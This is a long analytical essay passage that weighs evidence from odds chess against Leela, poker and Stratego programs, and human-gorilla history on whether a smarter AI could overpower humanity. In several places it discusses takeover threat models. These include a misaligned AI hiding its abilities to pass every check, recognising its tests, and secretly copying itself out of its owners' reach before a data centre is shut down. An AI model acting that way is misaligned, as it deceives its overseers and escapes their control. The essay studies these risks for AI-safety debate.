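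Joel Benjamin, IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, played eight games against Leela at knight odds in January 2025. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved in a second or so. Benjamin won 4½–3½, with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to Kaufman's report, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, Kaufman's team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000, and Leela won one game and lost none over the rest of the match. Kaufman acknowledged that this might have been luck.

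On 29 November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played 31 games against Leela at rook odds, with prize money and a 90+30 time control. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares the players' moves with Stockfish's, using Lichess's accuracy percentage. No player won a game with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%. The winners found ways to simplify into winning endgames. The losers rarely made obvious blunders, but they faced one complicated position after another until they overlooked something, sometimes because they were short of time.

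The result probably understates how well Leela played. Most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' official ratings often lag behind their strength. Leela also took early draws by repetition in games where a stronger opponent would have played on, which lowered its score against the weaker players.

The hardest test for the humans came in 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela. Leela started without its queen, and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Even so, several grandmasters and nine international masters fell short, and only Felix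 Xie among them came close to an even score, losing 25–32. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, was the only player to win the prize, finishing 20–14 after a losing record on his first day. He said that his earlier practice in one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

Xiong adapted successfully, but he is one of the best blitz players in the world, and he needed a large handicap and a lot of practice. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, adapted by playing for draws in a 14-game match at rook odds. He locked the pawns and then moved his king back and forth, much as the anti-computer players of the 1990s had kept their positions closed. He lost 2½–11½, with all of his points coming from draws, according to his posts in Kaufman's thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He scored about 18%, while the formula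 and Kaufman's break-even ratings would predict roughly 0.5%.

### What extra time is worth

Time is a resource in these matches as much as material is. Leela moves within a second or two even when its opponent has an hour and a half, so a longer time limit gives extra thinking time almost entirely to the human.

| Player | Handicap | Time limit | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
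| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |

Caruana was the world number two. Benjamin was rated far lower, at 2473 FIDE, but had enough time to think. Caruana's and Benjamin's scores come from the thread that Blass quotes, and Nakamura's come from Kaufman's thread.

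After the Jerusalem event, Leela's team compared its rook-odds results in blitz with those from the slower games in Jerusalem. In 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents had an average rating of 2714, which gives Leela an Elo performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem its opponents averaged 2166, and the same calculation gives 2321. Leela's performance rating was almost 600 points lower when the humans had more time to think.

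A sixty-move game gives each player two hours at 90+30 and five minutes at 3+2. Two hours is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth almost 130 points. The team usually estimates the gap between blitz and classical chess at 500 points, and it concluded that time is even more valuable in odds games. Its 2023 article on contempt gives a much lower rule of thumb of 50 points per doubling, which would make the gap only 230 points.

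The 600-point gap may be too high because the two groups of opponents were so different, and Leela generally performs better against stronger players. Against the titled players in Jerusalem its performance was 2417, which would reduce the gap to about 490. Either way, thinking time was worth hundreds of points, more than the difference between a strong club player and a master.

*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in long games has a "fair time control", because their chances fall steadily as the games get shorter. Time and material are therefore interchangeable to some extent. A player who can't hold a knight advantage with three minutes on the clock may hold it with an hour. This works only because the rules of chess make the engine wait while the human thinks, which an AI in an open contest would not have to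 do.

### Does this carry over to AI?

Leela has not refuted titotal's claim that enough resources beat any opponent. Even near-beginners can win when Leela starts without its bishops and knights. One person who had played perhaps 15 normal games in his life beat it after about nine attempts. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which compares results across handicaps, also reports that Leela is not invincible, though it usually overcomes its disadvantage. But humans need far more extra material than titotal's games suggested, because he tested this against an engine that wasn't trying to exploit human mistakes. People estimating how much of an advantage they need over a misaligned AI could make the same error if they test themselves against systems that aren't trying to beat them in particular.

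Many of titotal's readers objected that an AI would not start the fight while it was weak. One wrote that a malevolent AGI "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position." A commenter on LessWrong argued more generally that someone who is cleverer than his opponent but has fewer resources would look for allies, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. A scenario in which a weak AI takes on all the world's armies therefore assumes that it uses a worse strategy than a human would in its place. A chess player can't hide resources or put off the fight until he is stronger, because both players can see every piece and the side without a queen has to start the game anyway.

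This objection is strong against the idea of an early war, but titotal's scenario begins with people finding the AI before it is ready, so the disagreement is about detection. The AI would have to pass every check until it had gathered enough resources, without openly using the abilities it was hiding. Its developers could test copies of it, but more tests may not help much if the AI can recognise them. Handicap matches don't measure whether an AI would be better at hiding than people would be at detecting it.

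Others doubt that the size of the gap in chess is any guide to the real world. A LessWrong commenter noted that anyone can draw against a perfect player at noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that intelligence soon stops helping. Chess is larger and the real world much larger still, so the commenter expects a small advantage in intelligence to matter far more there than in chess. Another replied that the real world is also much less predictable. A far more intelligent forecaster might be no better at predicting the weather on a given day next year, and a single struggle for control might depend on luck in the same way.

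Kaufman estimates that at the start of a game, if a particular pawn is worth 1, a knight is worth about 3, a rook slightly more than 4 and a queen about 8. He has an unusual amount of evidence, since Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games by December 2025. Even so, strong players keep misjudging the handicaps. Nakamura expected the change from a knight to a rook handicap to make much more difference than it did. There are no games to show how much an army, an electricity grid or a month's warning would help against a superintelligence, so nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be.

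## Poker, backgammon and Stratego: chance and hidden information

Chess players can see the whole board and never roll dice, so the engines' record may not apply to conflict in general. A player who sees everything only has to calculate further ahead than the opponent. In poker, a weak player sometimes holds the better cards, and a good player wins partly by learning the other's habits. Wars and negotiations look more like poker, with both luck and hidden information. If these protect the weaker side, the evidence from chess overstates the effect of a capability gap.

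Luck protects the weaker side in a short contest. Hidden information protects it much less than one might expect, because in some games a player can choose a strategy that no opponent can learn to beat.

### The minimax theorem

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each throw at random, with equal probability, wins as often as he loses in the long run, even against an opponent who knows how he chooses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that strategies like this exist in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan that gives the probability of each move in every situation the player could face.

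Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The theorem is

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player has to reveal x, and the second player then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player has to reveal y first. Going first looks like a disadvantage, since the other player can adapt. According to the theorem it costs nothing on average, provided that both players may randomise. The number v is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy for the first player is a strategy x* that achieves the maximum on the left, so

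u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y

"Every y" includes the strategy of an opponent who has studied x* for years. This is the one exact sense in which adaptation is useless, and it doesn't depend on a gap in ability.

The guarantee covers only the average result, so the opponent can still win single games. In a fair game, which has a value of zero, an opponent who makes no mistakes will break even on average against an equilibrium strategy. Study therefore helps a weaker player only until he has removed all his mistakes.

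### A worked example: Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a tiny version of poker in 1950 that is simple enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or bet 1 chip, and after that bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

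The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. With a king he always bets or calls. With a queen he checks when he can and calls a bet one time in three. With a jack he never calls, but after a check he bluffs one time in three.

The table gives the first player's average winnings in chips if he knows all this and plays the rest of the hand as well as possible.

| First player's card | He checks | He bets |
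|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| King | +7/6 | +7/6 |

The case where the first player holds the queen shows how these numbers are calculated. The second player is equally likely to have the king or the jack. If the first player checks and then folds to any bet, he loses 1 chip against the king. Against the jack he wins 1 chip two times in three and loses 1 chip when the second player bluffs, an average gain of 1/3. His overall average is therefore −1/3. If he calls instead of folding, he loses 2 chips against the king and wins an average of 4/3 against the jack, which also averages to −1/3. The two choices are equally good because the second player bluffs with the jack exactly one time in three.

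The first player receives each card a third of the time, so the best he can do is

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18

However well he adapts, the second player wins at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

If the second player never bluffs, the first player can fold his queen to every bet and bet every king, which raises his average from −1/18 to +1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player bluffs with every jack, the first player can win 1/6 of a chip per hand by calling with his queen. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) measures exploitability relative to an exact solution of the game, which here wins the second player 1/18 of a chip per hand. Exploitability is therefore 1/18 + 1/18 = 1/9 of a chip per hand for the player who never bluffs, 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9 for the one who always bluffs, and zero for the equilibrium strategy.

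An equilibrium strategy also passes up some profits. A first player who bluffs with every jack loses nothing extra against an equilibrium strategy, although a second player who noticed could exploit this by calling with every queen. But always calling with a queen would make the second player exploitable too.

### Backgammon and the first solved poker game

Backgammon has dice but no hidden information. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. An early version lost 13 points in 51 games against leading players. A later version, trained on about 1.5 million games, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games, which is too few to tell which of them was better. As in chess and Go, people adapted partly by copying the machine. Some players changed how they played certain opening rolls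 because TD-Gammon rated other moves higher. Successors such as Snowie and GNU Backgammon became stronger than any human, and players now use programs like these to check their own moves.

Poker took longer because a player has to hide information as well as cope with luck. In January 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, which plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A perfectly adapted opponent could win about 0.1 big blinds per hundred hands from Cepheus, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. At 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, he would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. If luck moves the result of a typical hand by about 5 big blinds, it would move his lifetime total by about 39,000, and he would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

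### Libratus and the professionals

No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, is far too large to solve this way. Brown and Sandholm put the two-player version at 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^13 for the game that Cepheus plays. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, a no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon University. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm and his students then scrapped the program and started again.

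Their new program, Libratus, played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days in January 2017. Two of them had also played Claudico. The humans shared a $200,000 prize pool, divided according to how well they did against the machine. After 120,000 hands, Libratus had won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 75. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

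The professionals worked together to find weaknesses in Libratus. For the first two betting rounds, Libratus followed a strategy it had computed in advance from a simplified model of poker. The model included only some of the possible bet sizes, and Libratus rounded any other bet to a nearby size in the model. Rounding $101 to $100 makes little difference, but a $150 bet calls for a noticeably different response than a $100 bet. Opponents who tried enough unusual sizes could therefore find the ones that Libratus handled worst.

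Each night Libratus chose several bet sizes to add to its model, based on how often its opponents had used them in the first betting round that day and how far each was from the nearest size already in the model. The professionals' bets therefore in effect determined which gaps it filled first. It computed new strategies for responding to those sizes and by morning had added the ones that were ready.

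Libratus mostly did not try to learn and exploit the humans' habits, since a program that does this becomes exploitable itself. It computed an equilibrium response to each new bet size, and Brown and Sandholm point out that such a response works against anyone who makes that bet. The patches to KataGo, by contrast, stopped working when an attacker used a slightly different ring. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus computed a new strategy during the hand for the exact amounts bet. It also varied its own bet sizes between hands, so the professionals had to keep adapting. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), they agreed by the end that they had faced a formidable player.

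Nobody knows how exploitable Libratus was in the full game, which is too large to calculate this. Brown and Sandholm could compute exploitability only in smaller versions of poker. In the 20-day match, four experts could not find and exploit weaknesses faster than the program repaired them.

### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

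DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing itself, using a method that provably reaches an equilibrium in simple games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon in April 2022 and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. Calculating exploitability in Stratego takes too much computation, so Perolat and colleagues could not check how close DeepNash had come to an equilibrium.

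A commenter on sanxiyn's *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* (2022) wondered why DeepMind's program, DeepNash, hadn't kept improving until it beat the best human every time. Part of the answer is that no program could. Perolat and colleagues expect even an exact equilibrium strategy to lose some games to much weaker opponents. Most of DeepNash's few losses to a program called Celsius1.1 came when Celsius1.1 attacked early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails but sometimes wins a lot of material.

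DeepNash could still have been much better. In November 2025 researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and two other universities presented Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Like DeepNash, it learned by playing itself, but it also searches before each move. One network guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and Ataraxos samples many arrangements that fit the guess. It plays each candidate move forward in these arrangements, averages the results and shifts probability towards the moves that did best. It then picks its move at random using those probabilities. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost of training Ataraxos at less than $8,000 and of repeating DeepNash's training at $3 million to $4.5 million.

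Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran calls the best Stratego player ever. He played them over three weeks so that he could prepare between games. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would do at least this well in 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 series. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship.

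The series is unusually good evidence because only Niemeijer could adapt, which another former world champion considered a large handicap for the machine. Ataraxos used the same strategy throughout and won, whereas Libratus needed overnight repairs. But twenty games gave Niemeijer far less practice than KataGo's attackers had, so his failure to find a weakness doesn't show that there isn't one.

Similar programs have since appeared in other games with hidden information. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which beat the world's best human players at Fog of War chess, a variant in which each side sees only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game in which each side sees only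 its own territory and the squares next to it. The program ranked first in the public league for ten consecutive weeks. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, which means they won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

### How luck hides skill

A 36% chance of winning one game is much better than Magnus Carlsen's expected score of about 0.9% against Stockfish. The number of games decides how much that chance is worth. Suppose a favourite wins 55% of single games, which in chess would correspond to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and that luck in one game has no effect on the next. The favourite loses a 101-game match if he wins 50 games or fewer. On average he wins 55.55, and the typical deviation from that average is

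√(101 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5.0

Fifty wins are therefore only about one standard deviation below average, and the favourite loses the match about 16% of the time. In 1,001 games he wins 550.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7. He loses the match only if he finishes more than three standard deviations below that average, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

| Games in the match | A 55% favourite loses | An 85% favourite loses |
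|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 15% |
| 11 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 101 | 16% | practically never |
| 1,001 | 0.07% | practically never |

The 85% column roughly matches Ataraxos' results against Niemeijer if draws count as half a win. With a lead that large, an upset is very unlikely even over 11 games.

Poker takes far more hands than this to show which player is better. Based on the statistics Brown and Sandholm report for the Libratus match, the result of a typical hand varied by about 14 big blinds, while the program's average win was 0.147 big blinds per hand. Luck therefore affected a single hand about a hundred times as much as skill did. At that rate, a professional would be ahead about 46% of the time after 100 hands, 37% after 1,000 and 15% after 10,000. Someone who watched only an evening's play could easily have concluded that the humans were just as good.

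A conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI would presumably happen only once, but so did the Libratus match, which consisted of many hands. The role of luck would depend on how many uncertain steps decided the outcome, and whether one lucky step could settle it. If the AI gained ground over years through thousands of small successes in business, persuasion and computer security, the conflict would be more like the 1,001-game match, and a modest advantage could be enough for it to win. The conflict would be closer to a single game if everything depended on whether engineers could shut down one data centre before the AI copied itself elsewhere.

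The stronger side should prefer a contest of many small steps, which an AI would get by avoiding open confrontation. The weaker side should look for a gamble that can settle the contest quickly, as Celsius1.1 did against DeepNash. But if humanity had to win every time, luck would work against it. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of taking control, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

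The weaker side's chance of winning by luck depends little on adaptation. A player who wins 45% of single games would win just as many if he never learned anything about his opponent. So chance is a good objection to the claim that the weaker side is certain to lose, but it doesn't support the idea that the weaker side can overcome the gap by learning.

### Where the guarantee fails

The minimax theorem covers only two-player games. Brown and Sandholm chose the two-player form of poker partly because two opponents at the same table can work together against a third. Even without collusion, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee nothing when there are three players. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker with four cards, mathematicians have found a family of equilibria in which the second player can move winnings between the other two by changing his play. All three are still playing equilibrium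 strategies, and the second player's average result stays the same.

A program can still play well in games with more than two players. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against professionals, five at a time, and won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands. A player with no advantage would do that well about 3% of the time. The humans were not allowed to cooperate against Pluribus, which made the game more like a set of two-player contests. Games in which players form alliances have been harder. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports that Cicero, Meta's program for the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy, reached the top 10% of an online league, and that its creator described it as human-level. A conflict over AI would probably involve many governments, companies and AI systems,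 so a guarantee that holds only between two players would not cover it.

The theorem also fails when the game is not zero-sum. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Keeping right is an equilibrium strategy because neither driver gains by switching while the other keeps right, but it doesn't protect against a driver who keeps left. An equilibrium strategy is safe in a zero-sum game because an opponent can hurt you only by helping himself. In a real conflict both sides can lose. An AI that depends on power stations and chip factories would suffer if a war destroyed them, so humans could make threats or offer a deal. A deal could leave both sides better off than a fight, which is impossible in poker.

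The guarantee also covers only the moves in the model used to compute the strategy. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a small poker game with three bet sizes, using a program whose model contained only two. When the program rounded the missing bet to a nearby size, a perfect opponent could win 146.5 big blinds per hundred hands. When it computed a new strategy after seeing the bet, that figure fell to 11.9. The program could do this because the rules of poker define every legal bet in advance. An open contest has no such list, so a program might not recognise a missing move until the opponent had used it.

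## Humans and gorillas: where the human advantage came from

Unlike chess and poker, the contest between humans and gorillas has no rules limiting what humans can do. Russell and Ngo use the gorilla comparison to support the premise that thinking ability leads to control. But humans differ from gorillas in more than thinking ability. They also talk, copy each other closely, live in far larger groups and inherit tools that nobody alive invented. What the comparison implies about AI depends on which of these differences gave humans their advantage.

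### Larger brains or inherited knowledge

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), disputes the simplest explanation of why humans control the planet, which is that their larger brains make them more intelligent. She observes that introductions to AI risk often start with this explanation and then argue that anything more intelligent than humans would triumph over them in turn.

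Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of ordinary ability today. Fetching water may take Alice a whole day, but Bob can have imported drinks delivered to his door. The intelligence behind Bob's power is mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob can also use banks and phones to coordinate with strangers, while Alice had perhaps an occasional gathering of several tribes. Among people with the same inheritance, individual intelligence makes less difference than one might expect, since geniuses today live much like everyone else.

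The cumulative culture explanation attributes the human advantage to knowledge and tools that people pass on and add to over generations, so that each generation starts ahead of the last. Its best-known advocate is Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard. In an interview with Tyler Cowen, *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, he describes a "collective brain" in which people invent by learning from each other, so larger and better connected populations tend to have better tools.

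In *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a March 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the humans who replaced them. Among primates, larger brains usually go with better problem-solving, so the newcomers may have been less able as individuals. DNA suggests that Neanderthals in Europe lived in very small groups and that the expanding population was larger. Henrich suspects that institutions linking many groups let the newcomers maintain better tools, possibly including bows and arrows, but he says nobody knows exactly what gave them the advantage. The example is weakened by the fact that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and Henrich himself puts its correlation with IQ at only about 0.24.

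Stranded explorers make a cleaner comparison, since they belonged to the same species as the locals. European expeditions regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. On one expedition in Australia, the camels escaped and did well because they could smell water from a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person. Humans rely on learned methods to find water and make plants safe to eat. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide, and rinsing it improves the taste but leaves too much of the poison. South American peoples developed a long process that makes it safe. When the crop reached Africa, people ate it without the full process and developed goitre. The poison works too slowly for one person to connect it with the food, and Henrich thinks the method spread because people copied the healthier families, whether or not anyone understood why it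 worked.

These examples all compare humans with other humans, so they don't explain why gorillas have no cassava recipes. A Stone Age genius brought up in modern America could learn to use a bank account, but a gorilla could not. The capacity to absorb culture is biological. In Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich calls it a specialised product of natural selection and thinks genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Both readings are therefore partly right, because Bob's lead over Alice comes from culture, while Alice's lead over a gorilla depends on a brain that can learn from other people.

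### Why chimpanzees never developed technology

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Ngo compared humans with chimpanzees, which are closer relatives of humans than gorillas are. He listed three things that set humans apart: brains that he recalled as three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's; a range of small adaptations that make humans better at learning from others, such as infants' attention to speech and their urge to imitate; and a childhood spent in a rich culture. He doubted that the basic way the brain works had changed much, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently.

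According to Ngo, chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but natural selection never directed it at technology. They evolved without a cumulative culture to learn from, so a talent for learning techniques would have gained them little. Henrich told Patel that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and that where nobody knows much, an animal does better to use its brain for solving problems alone. He thinks the human lineage overcame this obstacle because several conditions coincided two or three million years ago. The climate had begun to change at a rate that made the previous generation's knowledge useful, human ancestors had hands free for tools, and predators on the savanna probably forced them into large groups, where somebody was more likely to know something worth copying.

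Ngo adds that culture accumulates only if learners copy accurately. Suppose a recipe has ten steps and each learner copies each step correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the recipe survives ten generations intact is

0.95^(10 × 10) = 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If learners get each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The example ignores the possibility that someone notices a mistake and corrects it, but it shows how a modest improvement in copying could separate a species that keeps its inventions from one that loses them, even if their members are similarly clever.

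If Ngo's account is right, chimpanzees with a human's motivation to learn from others, brought up in an equally rich culture, could do a range of jobs, mostly manual labour but perhaps also operating machines. Nobody can breed such chimpanzees to test this, so the nearest evidence comes from a handful raised in human families, such as Washoe. Ngo calls those results moderately impressive but very uncertain. Yudkowsky rejected the account and said he had a more detailed explanation of what AI systems would need to reach general intelligence. He would not publish it because it might help people build such systems, so readers cannot compare it with Ngo's.

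### Elephants and gnats

Grace argues that intelligence alone does not give one species control over another, since species with every level of intelligence exist side by side. Elephants do not rule gnats, and they have no obviously greater control over the environment. She finds a similar pattern among people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent.

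The example of elephants and gnats is a good objection to the claim that any advantage in intelligence leads to control, but a weaker one to the claim that a large enough advantage does. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and elephants can't turn their intelligence into tools that their grandchildren can improve. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who commented on Ngo's notes in Ngo and Yudkowsky, suggested that humans may be the least intelligent species in which culture can accumulate. If so, intelligence would bring little control up to that point and a great deal beyond it, which fits both elephants and humans.

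Differences between people may also be too small to show much about how intelligence affects power. Ngo agreed with an argument he expected from Yudkowsky, that humans cannot vary as much as separate species do because they all interbreed. Barnes was not sure, since chance variation in how brains develop could still be large. Grace thinks human differences are large, at least in performance. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur and random play at between 400 and 2,800, based on guesses from an online forum. But strong chess players have spent years studying other people's games, so much of the 2,000-point gap comes from training, and the gap is weak evidence about the effect of raw intelligence on power.

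Grace also separates two claims. One is that whoever has more control now will gain still more. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will overtake a rival who starts with more control. The AI argument depends on the second, and she knows of no reason to believe it in general. The human lineage is one example of the second, since its early members presumably controlled no more than other apes did. But they needed millions of years to overtake the other apes, and nobody was watching for it or trying to stop them.

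### What each reading implies for AI

If individual intelligence gave humans control, a machine more intelligent than any human should be able to gain control over humans in the same way. Its makers' libraries and factories would matter little, and a single machine might be enough.

If the human advantage came mostly from culture, a single machine slightly cleverer than a person is much less frightening. Grace compares it with a Stone Age genius, who gained almost nothing from being one. Even with access to modern knowledge, the machine would be competing with whole societies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the remaining work quick. By Grace's estimate, someone who expects a machine a little better than von Neumann to invent better weapons on its own is wrong by a factor of about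 a hundred thousand. She allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual, such as a mathematical problem too hard for any human. In such work, the first machine to surpass the best person also surpasses all of humanity.

Unlike gorillas, humans would also bring their accumulated culture to the contest. But the AI would bring much of the same culture, because its developers train it on human writing. Grace concedes this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from that shared culture and at coordinating with each other. They would then probably be in an even stronger position than the simple reading implies, and she grants that her correction might make little difference to the outcome.

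Patel put the case to Henrich more strongly. Young people take many years to learn what the previous generation knows. Hunters in foraging societies peak between about 36 and 40, and at 18 they don't yet catch enough to feed themselves. An AI could pass on everything it knows by copying itself, and the copies could share what they learned directly. If a population's size and connectedness drive its progress, billions of AIs in constant contact would be a collective brain unlike any in history.

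Henrich saw "great potential" in this but raised several doubts, while saying he had no strong opinions. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, which perfect copies would not make, and others came from chance meetings. Wars, epidemics and bad harvests also force people to try new things, and he worried that a population of identical AIs would have too little variety and too few shocks. Patel replied that exact copies of one excellent team could work on a thousand problems. Henrich answered that the team might not suit the world ten years later, but accepted that running many different versions could solve this. His doubts are about how inventive AIs would be, and even AIs that invented nothing could make better use of existing knowledge than any group of people.

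A better reason for doubt is that access to knowledge is not the same as access to power. Grace notes that people also learn from living in a society and from things like factories, whose owners benefit from design work that may never have been written down. Much of a modern person's power also comes from having a job, property, legal rights and people who listen, and humans could refuse these to AIs. She expects AIs, or rather their owners, to sell most of the AIs' work, so the results would add to the stock that everyone uses. This assumes that humans still control the AIs. An AI that had secretly copied itself out of its owners' reach could keep its discoveries without their permission.

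The cultural explanation weakens one reason for expecting a sudden leap in AI. In Ngo's view, humans shot ahead of chimpanzees partly because they began to learn from a culture that no earlier species had. AIs learn from that culture from the start, so they have already had this gain. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also doubts that AI development will repeat such a sharp speed-up. Carl Shulman, another commenter in Ngo and Yudkowsky, replied that there could be other leaps. An AI that made fewer mistakes per step could carry out much longer chains of reasoning, just as accurate copying preserves longer recipes. This might allow what he called a "super-culture", which would not work with humans.

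### What happened to the gorillas

The two subspecies of eastern gorilla show how much depends on what the stronger side wants. The Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorillas in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo fell from an estimated 16,900 in 1994 to 3,800 in 2015, a loss of 77%. *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), from Senckenberg, the German research institute whose scientist led the assessment, gives a more recent estimate of fewer than 7,000, after a fall of roughly 60% in about 20 years. The higher figure comes from newer surveys and does not mean the population has grown.

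Human intelligence cannot have changed much in those years, but the amount of fighting, mining and deforestation in the gorillas' forests did. Poachers and traffickers harm gorillas on purpose, but most of the damage is a by-product of people pursuing other aims. This fits Russell's view that machines could be dangerous without malice.

Mountain gorillas have done better. Their number fell below 620 in the 1980s and is now above 1,000, according to Senckenberg. The usual figure of 1,063 combines two surveys, which counted 604 animals in the Virunga Massif and 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forests, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population*. The Virungas had only 242 in 1981, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain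 gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that preliminary results of a new census show a further increase.

The gorillas recovered because governments and charities protected their forests, enforced the law and sent vets, not because the gorillas adapted. Ugandan communities nearby receive a share of the income from gorilla tourism, which gives them a reason to want the animals alive. The gains are fragile. Senckenberg warns that they could quickly reverse if protection stopped, and ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that Bwindi's gorillas are increasing while their forest is not. The recovery supports Russell's description of gorillas as dependent on what humans allow, but it also shows that losing control need not mean dying out. The AI argument therefore depends heavily on its premise about misaligned goals, because a capability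 gap alone doesn't determine how the stronger side will treat the weaker one.

Gorillas also had little chance to adapt to humans. They breed slowly, have no cumulative culture and could not know what a mine was for. Their decline is evidence about a weaker side that barely adapts, so it can't show whether one that adapts well would also have lost.

### Could the weaker side shape the stronger side's goals?

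Gorillas had no influence over what humans came to want, whereas people build AI and can try to give it goals. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, asks how well this could work across a very large capability gap. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and describes the results in seven imaginary memoirs by the humans.

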